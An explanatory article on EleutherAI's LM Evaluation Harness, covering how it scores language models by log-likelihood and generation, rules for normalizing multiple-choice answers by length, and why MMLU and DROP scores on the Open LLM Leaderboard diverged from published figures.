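# EleutherAI's writing on the LM Evaluation Harness and on how to evaluate language models

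## How the LM Evaluation Harness tests a model

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, lm-eval for short, is an open-source library that runs benchmarks on language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with reference answers. The harness turns each question into text, passes the text to a model, collects the output and computes a score, all through one interface for many benchmarks and many models. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, maintains it. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, is a wrapper around the harness, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

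In *year one*, a retrospective from July 2021, EleutherAI members recount how the group started GPT-Neo, a project to build its own large language model. The obvious model to compare it with was GPT-3, which OpenAI had presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024, revised May 2026) that Brown and colleagues documented most of their test set-ups thoroughly but released no code. Anyone who wanted to compare another model with GPT-3 had to rebuild the tests from the description. The harness provided a public version of the tests that others could reuse. Its original goal was specifically to compare results with the GPT-3 paper, according to the README of EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026).

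In the 2024 version of *Lessons from the Trenches*, the developers also write that they often struggled to reproduce results from other papers, and that they built the harness so that researchers could run any benchmark on any model. The comparison table on the Hugging Face model card for GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model, illustrates the situation at the time. It mixes figures that developers reported for their own models with figures from harness runs, with a note that the two might not be directly comparable.

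### The log-likelihood of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokenizers differ between models, so the same sentence may be nine tokens for one model and twelve for another.

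The prompt is the text that the model has to continue. It may contain solved examples before the real question, and the GPT-3 paper distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot tests by the number of examples. The model's weights don't change when it processes these examples.

A model that merely continues text may never produce a tidy answer to a multiple-choice question, particularly if it is small or its developers have not trained it to follow instructions. The harness can test such a model anyway, by measuring how probable the model makes each of the possible answers. Call the prompt x, with n tokens, and one possible answer y, with m tokens. Biderman and colleagues set out the computation in four steps:

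1. Join the prompt and the answer, and drop the answer's last token, since nothing after it needs predicting.
2. Run the model once on the remaining n + m − 1 tokens. The model returns a prediction for the next token at every position at the same time, and the last m of these predictions are the ones for the answer.
3. Convert the raw outputs at those m positions into log-probabilities, and read off the value for the token that the answer actually has there.
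4. Add up the m values.

In symbols:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₀ | x) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀) + … + log p(yₘ₋₁ | x, y₀, …, yₘ₋₂)

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the answer has three. The model runs on 22 tokens, and only the last three predictions count toward the score. If they give the answer's tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and their sum is −2.41. This is the logarithm of 0.09, the probability that the model would write exactly this answer if it sampled each token from its predicted probabilities.

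For a multiple-choice question, the harness repeats this for every option and takes the option with the highest total log-probability as the model's choice. Four options need at most four runs. A single-token option needs no extra run, because any run that includes the prompt already gives the prediction for the next token. If the options are just the letters A to D, one run is enough. Longer answers tend to get lower totals, so the harness also reports accuracy corrected for length.

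The same run also shows whether each answer token was the most probable one at its position. If every token was, the model would have produced the answer word for word under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

Tokenizing the prompt and answer separately does not always give the same tokens as tokenizing the joined text. A stray space is often the cause, because many tokenizers treat a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the bare word. The harness therefore moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer, which fixes most cases.

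### Three kinds of request

Everything the harness measures comes from three kinds of request to a model. The log-likelihood request is the computation above.

A rolling log-likelihood request scores a whole document instead of an answer. The prompt is just an empty string or a beginning-of-text token, and the harness adds up the log-probabilities of all the document's tokens. From this sum it computes perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

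Documents are often longer than a model can process at once. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the harness scores a 4,500-token document in three separate chunks. The first few tokens in each chunk are hard to predict because they have almost nothing before them. This penalizes models with short limits, whose text is split into more chunks. Overlapping the chunks reduces the penalty, but moving the window forward by 512 tokens at a time instead of 2,048 can take four times the computation. Biderman and colleagues kept the separate chunks. The bias shrinks as models' limits grow, but comparing perplexities between models with very different limits still requires some care.

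The third request is generation. The model continues the prompt until it produces a stop string, such as a line break, and the harness then searches the text for the answer. It usually uses a pattern that matches a number or letter in an expected place, and whoever sets up the test can chain several such steps with a component called a filter. Generation is closer to how people use models, but the harness can mark a correct answer wrong if it appears in an unexpected form. The settings for random sampling also affect the result.

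Some models don't support all three kinds of task. The chat interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic return no log-probabilities that the harness can use, so EleutherAI lists them as supporting generation only. A model that runs on the tester's own machine can normally take every kind of task. Testers therefore often have to use generation for a commercial chat model, and its score may come from a different kind of measurement than an open model's score on the same benchmark.

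### Bits per byte

Perplexity has a flaw as a yardstick between models. It is an average per token, and models with different tokenizers do not have the same tokens. Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which a computer stores it:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

The logarithm gives the average number of bits the model needs to encode one token, and the fraction converts this to an average per byte. Take a text of 1,000 bytes. One tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and its model has a perplexity of 16, which is 4 bits per token. Another cuts it into 200 tokens and its model has a perplexity of 32, or 5 bits per token. The first model looks twice as good by perplexity, yet both need 1,000 bits for the text, so both score 1 bit per byte. (The paper prints the formula in two forms, the first with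 a stray minus sign that would make every score negative.)

The harness also reports perplexity per word and per byte, so that the results don't depend on how a model tokenizes text. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a 2021 blog post by Leo Gao, states the general rule that all tasks should be independent of tokenization.

### Tasks, models and the three answer formats

The library's code has two parts, one for tasks and one that connects to models. A task is the harness's implementation of one benchmark. It specifies where the data come from, how to write the prompt, which answers to score and how to turn the results into a metric. The model part takes in a string and returns a string or a probability. It also handles tokenization, so a task never deals with tokens. Any task can therefore run on any supported model that accepts its kind of request, including newly added tasks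 and models.

Most tasks are short configuration files. ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science questions, shows how much a line or two in such a file can change. Take a made-up question in ARC's style, "Which object conducts electricity best?", with the options wooden spoon, copper wire, rubber band and glass rod. In the harness's standard file for ARC, these two lines do most of the work:

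```
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{choices.text}}"
```

The first is a template for the prompt and the second names the continuations to score. A third line tells the harness which option is correct. Changing the template and the continuations gives the other formats (slashes stand for line breaks):

| Format | Prompt | Continuations scored |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Question: Which object conducts electricity best? / Answer: | wooden spoon; copper wire; rubber band; glass rod |
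| Letter | Which object conducts electricity best? / A. wooden spoon / B. copper wire / C. rubber band / D. glass rod / Answer: | A; B; C; D |
| Hybrid | the same as in the letter format | wooden spoon; copper wire; rubber band; glass rod |

The file above produces the cloze format, which Brown and colleagues used for ARC. The prompt doesn't list the options, so a model may put much of its probability on "silver", a good answer that isn't scored. The letter format, which Biderman and colleagues call "MMLU-style", is the original format of MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. Its prompt lists the options, but the model has to connect an answer with its letter, which some weaker models fail to do. The hybrid format uses the letter file but scores the option texts instead of the labels. Harness versions before 0.4.0 tested MMLU this way. All three formats use the same questions and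 answer key, but one model's scores can differ widely between them.

One task file can build on another. The file for ARC's Challenge part has only three lines, which include the file for the Easy part and change the task's name and the part of the data to load. Each full file has a version number so that researchers can report exactly which variant they ran. Few-shot examples come from a split of the data that the file sets aside for them. If the file doesn't set one aside, they come from the training data, or from the validation data if there is no training data, and from other test questions only as a last resort.

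EleutherAI bases the default prompt on the procedure that people who train large models agree on, if there is one. Otherwise it uses a clear official implementation, then whatever people who evaluate models agree on, and finally the maintainers' own preference among the common versions. Putting trainers ahead of a benchmark's own authors is a practical choice, meant to limit the harm when readers compare numbers across papers, but it means that a default can differ from the test those authors designed.

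### Other experiments on the blog

EleutherAI's blog describes several smaller experiments from the same period, but only one of those below clearly ran on the harness. EleutherAI's *tuning on eval harness* reports training the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo for 1,100 steps simultaneously on all harness tasks that had training data, and calls the result "a tossup" against the untuned model. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.9% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 62.2% to 38.7% on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test that was not in the training data.

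Stella Biderman, Sid Black, Charles Foster, Leo Gao, Eric Hallahan, Horace He, Ben Wang and Phil Wang published EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings* on April 20, 2021. It describes a way to encode the order of tokens by rotating vectors. They compared methods by validation loss and perplexity, without the harness. In models of roughly 1.4 billion parameters, rotary embeddings reached a perplexity of 8.78, against 9.39 for the learned positions used in GPT-3. A separate evaluation of the two on 1.3-billion-parameter models found no strong trend, according to an AI-generated summary on PulseAugur.

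EleutherAI's *activation fns* compares 30 activation functions, the simple non-linear steps inside a network, in models of about 100 million parameters. Bits per byte ranged only from 1.145 to 1.151, and the author could not tell whether the differences were real because there were no repeat runs.

### Releases up to version 0.4.12

Version 0.4.0 introduced the configuration files and more flexible answer extraction. In September 2024 the developers added prototype support for questions that combine text and images. Since December 2025 the basic installation has left out the large software packages for running models, which users install separately.

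Version 0.4.11 came out in February 2026 and version 0.4.12 on May 11, 2026. According to its README, version 0.4.12 includes over 60 standard benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks and variants, though the package is still labeled "alpha". EleutherAI also warns there that vLLM, a popular program for running models fast, occasionally gives different outputs from Hugging Face's library, which matters when measuring small differences. EleutherAI treats the Hugging Face version as the reference and provides a script to compare the two.

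Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. That working can mention several candidate answers, so a pattern that searches the whole output could pick up the wrong one. A July 2025 change addresses this with a setting called `think_end_token`, described in the release notes for version 0.4.9.1 in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*. The user specifies the marker that ends a model's reasoning, and the harness removes the reasoning from the output. The setting works with Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang, three of the programs that run models locally.

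## Scoring multiple-choice answers of different lengths

Adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens generally favors short answers. A token's probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and each further token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. "Copper wire" can never score higher than "copper", because its total includes the log-probability of "copper". A long but predictable phrase can still beat a short, odd word. Leo Gao's normalization post on the EleutherAI blog describes four ways to choose an answer using log-likelihoods.

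### The four rules

Write L for the log-likelihood of an answer after the prompt, and L₀ for the log-likelihood of the same answer without the question.

| Rule | Score | Extra model runs | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | L | none | the harness, as `acc` |
| Per token | L ÷ number of tokens | none | GPT-3 on most tasks |
| Per byte | L ÷ number of bytes | none | the harness, as `acc_norm` |
| Unconditional | L − L₀ | one per option | GPT-3 on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE |

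Comparing the raw sums of token log-probabilities ranks the options by their probabilities. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives an average, which stops a long answer from losing merely because it has more terms in the sum. Dividing by the number of bytes has the same purpose, but an answer's length in bytes is the same for every model.

The unconditional rule corrects for how probable an answer is without the question. A model assigns a high probability to some common phrases after almost any prompt, and a low probability to rare wordings everywhere. Subtracting L₀ leaves the amount by which the question raises the answer's probability. This requires a second run for each option, so a question with four long options can take eight runs instead of four. The tester also has to decide what replaces the question in the second run: an empty string, a beginning-of-text token or a placeholder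 such as "Answer:". Gao remarks that the GPT-3 paper's only reason for using this rule on those three benchmarks was that it improved the results. The harness offers the rule as `acc_mutual_info`, which Biderman and colleagues describe as nonstandard.

An invented question shows that the four rules can pick four different answers.

| Option | L | Tokens | Bytes | L₀ | Per token | Per byte | L − L₀ |
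|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1 | 4 | −5 | −4.00 | −1.00 | 1 |
| B | −6 | 4 | 12 | −9 | −1.50 | −0.50 | 3 |
| C | −7 | 3 | 20 | −11 | −2.33 | −0.35 | 4 |
| D | −9 | 4 | 18 | −16 | −2.25 | −0.50 | 7 |

The highest score wins in each column. The raw sum picks A, the per-token rule B, the per-byte rule C and the unconditional rule D. The unconditional rule scores only how much the question changes the probability of each answer. It picks D because the question multiplies D's probability by about 1,100 and A's by less than three, even though the model is still about 150 times as likely to write A as D after the question.

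If a second model gives each option the same probability as the first model did, but its tokenizer splits C into five tokens instead of three, C's per-token score rises from −2.33 to −1.40. That beats B, so per-token scoring now picks C. C's per-byte score stays at −0.35. The harness doesn't report per-token scores because two models that agree on the probability of every string could still get different accuracies, which would break EleutherAI's rule that tasks should not depend on tokenization.

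In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) consider this argument irrelevant, because the scores only rank one question's options against each other, and the model and tokenizer stay the same for all of them. They also point out that dividing by length in characters treats "yes" and "no" differently just because "yes" has one more letter. If a model gives "yes" −1.0 and "no" −0.8, the raw sum picks "no", while the scores per character are −0.33 and −0.40 and pick "yes". Their objection is right about the ranking, but people also compare the resulting accuracies across models, and the tokenizer can affect that comparison, as option C shows. On most of the benchmarks that Gu and colleagues tested, though, the two kinds of length normalization gave average accuracies within about two points of each other.

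In his post, Gao explains what each scoring rule computes and why the harness leaves one out. He reports no experiments on the rules and doesn't say which one best measures a model's knowledge.

### Bytes or characters

Descriptions of `acc_norm` differ on the unit of length. The formula in the EleutherAI post divides by bytes, but Gao explains it as an average per character. Biderman and colleagues define `acc_norm` by bytes, while Gu and colleagues list the harness as using per-character scores. To find out which unit a given release uses, a tester has to check the line of code that measures the option's length.

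Whether log-likelihood is divided by characters or bytes hardly matters for English, because an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. If every option is in the same script, all the lengths grow by roughly the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the options mix scripts. Suppose a Russian question has the options "Газпром" (seven letters, 14 bytes) and "Microsoft" (nine letters, nine bytes), and a model gives each a log-likelihood of −7. Per character, the scores are −1.00 and −0.78, so "Microsoft" scores higher. Per byte, they are −0.50 and −0.78, so "Газпром" scores higher. Numbers, chemical formulas and brand names produce such mixtures in many languages.

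Some evidence also supports per-token scoring, the rule that EleutherAI rejected. In *Probability Metric + New Normalization*, a change to Hugging Face's evaluation library Lighteval, Kydlicek and Habib report that per-token scores worked better than `acc_norm` for most non-English languages. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was.

### Does the unconditional rule help?

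One argument for the unconditional rule is that correct answers lose probability to their synonyms. Asked what someone who wants to sit in water needs, a model may split its probability between "bath", "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath". If "whirlpool bath" is the only one of these listed, "puddle" may score higher. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) set an upper limit on this effect in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They add up the probabilities of all the listed options. The remainder is the most that synonyms can have taken, so if it is smaller than the gap between the top two options, synonyms cannot have changed the choice. With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", the remainder is 0.10, and adding all of it to "puddle" would give only 0.45.

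They then tested six models, including GPT-3, on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and part of MMLU, with up to eight solved examples in the prompt. When the prompt listed the options with letters and included at least one example, every model put a total probability close to 100% on the options. Accuracy did not always rise with that probability. Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and Meta's OPT 30B were most accurate when they put the least probability on the options. On MMLU, the rank correlation between this probability and accuracy was −0.84 for Curie and 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions. The MMLU results without examples help explain this. Adding the question to the prompt mostly moved probability from one option to another. It raised the total probability on the options by only about 3 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by about 12.

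The unconditional rule always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options. It generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models, which did best with the options listed. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend using it with a prompt that omits the options for models trained only on next-token prediction, and advise against it for instruction-tuned models. They had too few directly comparable models to isolate the effect of instruction tuning, FLAN-T5 had trained on two of the three benchmarks, and all six models are now old.

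The rule also has a theoretical weakness. Ranking options by L − L₀ is mathematically the same as ranking them by how probable each would make the question, so an answer that fits many different questions gets a lower score even when it is correct. This may partly explain the rule's mixed record. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, the GPT-3 team found that a version of it improved validation results on only 5 of 17 datasets.

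### OLMES sets a rule for each benchmark

Gu and colleagues made the comparison missing from the 2021 post, applying all four rules to 15 base models (1 billion to 70 billion parameters) on ten benchmarks in the cloze format. Each prompt contained five solved examples. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for nine of the benchmarks, along with the rule they adopted. Their length-normalized scores are based on length in characters.

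| Benchmark | Raw sum | Per character | Per token | Unconditional | Rule in OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 49.0 | unconditional |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 70.0 | per character |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 54.1 | unconditional |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 68.4 | unconditional |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 61.2 | per character |
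| MMLU | 39.5 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 42.2 | per character |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 64.1 | per character |
| Social IQa | 51.5 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 53.0 | per character |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 70.5 | raw sum |

The tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, puts each option into the prompt and scores the same continuation every time, so the choice of rule makes no difference.

No single rule is best on every benchmark. The unconditional rule was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, where it beat the raw sum by 21 points on average, but it scored almost 13 points lower than the raw sum on PIQA. It raised scores on ARC-Challenge and lowered them on ARC-Easy, although both contain school science questions in the same format. Gu and colleagues attribute its successes to the wording of the answers, because the three benchmarks they assign it to tend to have unexpected phrases among their options. Its lead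 on ARC-Challenge also disappears as models improve, and the per-character rule did better for Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

The choice between `acc` and `acc_norm` alone can change a score substantially. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, dividing by length, as `acc_norm` does, raised the average by 17 points. A paper that reports "accuracy on HellaSwag" without naming the rule therefore leaves out essential information.

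For most benchmarks, Gu and colleagues chose the rule with the best scores, or one very close to it, and also considered how much computation each rule needed. Choosing by score makes sense if a low score means the test failed to bring out what the model knows. But a rule can also raise scores for a bad reason. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the per-character rule had the highest average, but they rejected it because the gain was a side effect of "yes" having one more letter than "no". High scores on other benchmarks could also come from side effects that are harder to see.

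### Conflicting scores for ARC-Challenge

Before OLMES, developers had been publishing ARC-Challenge scores under different rules, formats and numbers of examples, often without describing them fully. Gu and colleagues gathered results from six sources and set them beside their own. This is a part of their comparison:

| | Open LLM Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Llama 3 model card | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
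| Solved examples | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Format | cloze | cloze | letter | better of the two |
| Scoring rule | per character | per character | raw sum | unconditional for cloze, raw sum for letter |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | – | 78.6 | 79.3 |

Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B score about the same on the leaderboard but are 11 points apart in Meta's model card for Llama 3. "25-shot ARC-Challenge" would be an accurate label for both sets of figures.

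The scoring rule explains only part of such gaps. Llama 3 8B scored between 53.6% and 58.4% in the cloze format with five examples, depending on the rule, but 79.3% in the letter format. The eight weakest of the 15 models scored close to chance in the letter format, so OLMES tests each model in both formats and keeps the better result.

### Answers of a single letter

With the letter format, every answer has the same length, so normalization is unnecessary. Tokenization still matters because of the space between "Answer:" and the letter. The tester can leave the space at the end of the prompt and score the token "D", or score a single token made up of a space and a "D". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on 15 models. On MMLU without solved examples, all 15 scored higher when the space was part of the answer token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them.

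Most of the gains were small. Llama 3.1 8B went from 61.5% to 63.9%, and with a prompt to reason step by step first, the remaining gain was no longer significant. But small gains still changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space in the answer. The largest effect, more than 11 points, was for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag.

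The harness moves a final space from the prompt to the answer, as the study recommends. Still, the study's result shows a limit to EleutherAI's aim of making tasks independent of tokenization. Dividing by the number of bytes can remove the token count from a score, but the model's probabilities still depend on how the text is split into tokens.

### Length bias in 2026

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length frequently replaces the bias toward short answers with one toward long answers. Suppose a model gives "Nile" −4.0 and "Nile River" −4.2, since "River" is easy to predict after "Nile". Per byte, the scores are −1.00 and −0.42, so the longer answer now scores higher even though it is no more correct. This may also happen on CommonsenseQA, where Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B-0424 scored 71.6% with the raw sum, 63.5%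 per character and 59.0% per token.

Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes the probability of each option given an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are. It needs no extra model runs. Across the benchmarks in the study, it showed less length bias than raw or length-normalized accuracy.

For models that also process images, *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) describes an advantage for longer options, the reverse of the problem in Gao's post. Length normalization and the unconditional rule both helped when the correct answer was the shorter one and hurt when it was the longer one, and the average gain was small or negative. Anyone who tests a correction on a benchmark with mostly short correct answers could easily mistake the gain for a real improvement.

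Cho et al. (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, are more concerned that models choose by superficial features of the options and pay too little attention to the question. They found both raw and length-normalized scores vulnerable to these features. Their own score measures how much the question changes each option's probability, an idea similar to the unconditional rule, and it stayed stable when they modified the options.

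The choice of rule matters even more for measures that use the size of the scores as well as their order. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that accuracy stays flat while a model's probability for the correct answer rises, until that answer overtakes the others. One smoother measure converts the normalized scores of all the options into shares that add up to 100% and records the correct option's share. In the invented example above, the top option under the raw sum, A, gets a share of 84%. The top option under the per-byte rule, C, gets only 31%, because dividing by length brings the scores closer together.

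## Comparing harness scores with published scores

EleutherAI built the harness to compare other models with GPT-3, but also used it to work out what OpenAI was selling. In 2021 OpenAI offered four models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, through its API, an interface for sending text to a model over the internet. It had not officially stated their sizes. The GPT-3 paper, however, gave benchmark results for eight models of known size. In the post "On the Sizes of OpenAI API Models", EleutherAI ran the four API models through the harness and looked for the closest published results. These are most of the rows, with accuracy in percent:

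| Model | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 54.3 | 52.1 | 43.6 | 70.2 |
| **Ada** | 51.6 | 52.9 | 43.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 54.7 | 75.1 |
| **Babbage** | 62.4 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 67.1 | 62.3 | 62.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| **Curie** | 68.5 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-3 13B | 72.5 | 67.9 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
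| GPT-3 175B | 76.2 | 70.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| **Davinci** | 74.8 | 70.2 | 78.1 | 80.4 |

The post matches the four API models to the models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. On WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA, every API model scores within 1.1 points of its match. Scores for neighboring sizes differ by at least 3.5 points on HellaSwag, so errors of this size are unlikely to change the matches on that benchmark.

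Comparing the models on only one benchmark could have given the wrong match. Babbage's PIQA score is closer to the 2.7B model's than to the 1.3B model's, and Curie's LAMBADA accuracy is slightly closer to the 2.7B model's than to its match's. All four API models score 1.2 to 2.7 points below the paper on LAMBADA, which looks more like a difference in the test than like chance. EleutherAI expected minor differences between its implementation of the tasks and OpenAI's, and thought OpenAI was probably fine-tuning its API models all the time. In the post, EleutherAI calls the match "pretty suggestive" but not ironclad.

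The comparison worked because it only had to distinguish models of very different sizes, while a public ranking has to distinguish models that are much closer together.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, started the Open LLM Leaderboard for much the same reason EleutherAI had started the harness. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* recounts that one of the company's teams wanted to compare several published models and found it nearly impossible. Papers and press releases gave scores without code, mostly from prompts or settings that favored the model. The leaderboard ran the harness on every model with the same settings.

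In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on the leaderboard's MMLU test than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face investigated and found three programs for running MMLU. The benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley had written the original code, which Meta had adapted for LLaMA. Stanford's HELM, a collection of benchmarks similar in purpose to the harness, had its own version, and so did the harness. All three showed the model five solved examples and listed the options with letters, but they differed in other ways:

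| | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the subject | yes | yes | no |
| Label before the question | none | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | none | none | "Choices:" |
| The model's answer | the most probable of the four letters | the text it generates | the most probable of the four full answers |

Under the original code, a model can be marked correct even if it would have written something other than the right answer. In Hugging Face's example, the most probable next token is "Zygote", which HELM would mark wrong.

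Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. These are six of them, with scores in percent:

| Model | HELM | Harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

Falcon-40B scored 3.9 points higher than LLaMA-65B with the harness but 7.8 points lower with the original code, which also placed it below LLaMA-30B. The ranking of the two 7B models also reversed. The harness produced a narrower range of scores. Strong models scored up to 15 points lower, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which the other two programs scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, gained about seven points.

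Hugging Face and EleutherAI disagree on what the harness scored. Hugging Face says it scored the letter together with the answer text, as in "C. The second pharyngeal arch", and could divide the score by the number of tokens. Biderman and colleagues describe the hybrid format, which scores only the answer texts, and they measure length in bytes. The results fit EleutherAI's account better. If the harness had scored the letter as well, the text after "C." would have been easy to predict, because the model could copy it from the prompt. The letter would then have largely decided the total, and LLaMA-65B should have scored close to its result with letters alone.

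The programs differed in both scoring and prompts, so the comparison can't separate their effects on the gap. Scoring is more likely to be the main cause, since HELM and the original code also had slightly different prompts and still agreed to within 2.4 points on every model.

Hugging Face also asked which program was best and left the question open. One option was to choose the program with the highest average score, to show as much of each model's ability as possible. The post identifies this as the original code, although HELM's average is 0.3 points higher in the post's table. Comparing the probabilities of only the four answer letters may help weak models too much, and many commercial models don't expose those probabilities.

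A contributor, ollmer, had rewritten the harness's MMLU task to resemble the original code and match its numbers, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. The harness had been consistent, so the old leaderboard's scores were comparable with one another, but not with the figure in Meta's paper, which was also labeled "MMLU".

In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM later checked developers' published MMLU scores against its own runs. It used the same five examples per subject for all models and the same prompts for all except Claude. It also published the raw prompts and predictions so that readers could trace a difference between scores to its cause.

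### Why correct DROP answers scored zero

Later in 2023 Hugging Face added three benchmarks to the leaderboard: WinoGrande, GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and DROP. In DROP, a model reads a paragraph and answers a question that requires counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer (precision) with the share of the reference's words that the model produced (recall):

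F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including some that did well on the other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* explains why. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman co-wrote it, according to the reference list in Biderman and colleagues, so the account comes from both organizations.

In one example the correct answer is 10. The model wrote "10", then two line breaks, then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The scoring code handled this as follows:

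1. It split the output at spaces and hyphens. Only line breaks separated "10" from "Passage:", so the two stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed the punctuation, including the colon.
3. It converted every piece that it could read as a number to a standard form. The reference answer 10 became "10.0". The piece containing "10" and "Passage" was not a number, so it stayed as it was.
4. It cleaned up the remaining whitespace, which finally separated "10" from "passage".
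5. It compared the two sets of words. The model's set contained "10" and the reference set contained "10.0", so they had nothing in common and F1 was zero.

Even with the number fixed, a correct answer would have had an F1 of only 0.25. Hugging Face lists seven words in the model's set, and one match out of seven gives a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1.

The extra words appeared because the harness used a full stop as the stop string for DROP. A model that had picked up the pattern of the solved examples would give its answer and then invent another passage and question, and generation ended only at the first full stop in that invented text. Better models imitated the pattern more closely, so they lost more points. The full stop also cut decimals short, so a model about to write 12.25 got only as far as 12. Zeno, a team that worked with Hugging Face to analyze the outputs of five models,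 found that none of the models got any decimal answers right.

Hugging Face tried cutting the stored outputs at the first line break instead. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, which supports the diagnosis. But the new cut could not restore digits that were already missing. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the model had started it correctly before the original cut. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that might have been incomplete. A full update of the leaderboard had already taken eight years of GPU time, and Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples.

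It also had no correct code to rerun them with. After talking to EleutherAI, Hugging Face concluded that the harness followed the official DROP code very strictly, so the harness developers had no mistake of their own to fix. DROP dates from 2019, before the GPT-3 paper popularized prompts with solved examples, and its scoring code worked badly when a model kept writing after its answer. Hugging Face removed DROP until someone developed a new version of the evaluation. With MMLU, the harness had instead departed from the benchmark's original code. Following the original code makes scores comparable with earlier ones, but the scores can still be wrong.

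In the discussion *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user trying to reproduce the leaderboard's DROP scores reported an F1 of 0.206 when the program processed two questions at a time and 0.146 when it processed eight. A maintainer replied that the leaderboard always processed one at a time, and that the number processed at once was known to affect scores on generated answers.

GSM8K stayed on the leaderboard with a similar fault. Its stop string was a colon, which cut off the answers of models that introduced their working with phrases like "Let's calculate:". Hugging Face later found models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, that had scored zero on GSM8K for this reason but did reasonably well on a harder mathematics test.

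### Version 2 and rescaled scores

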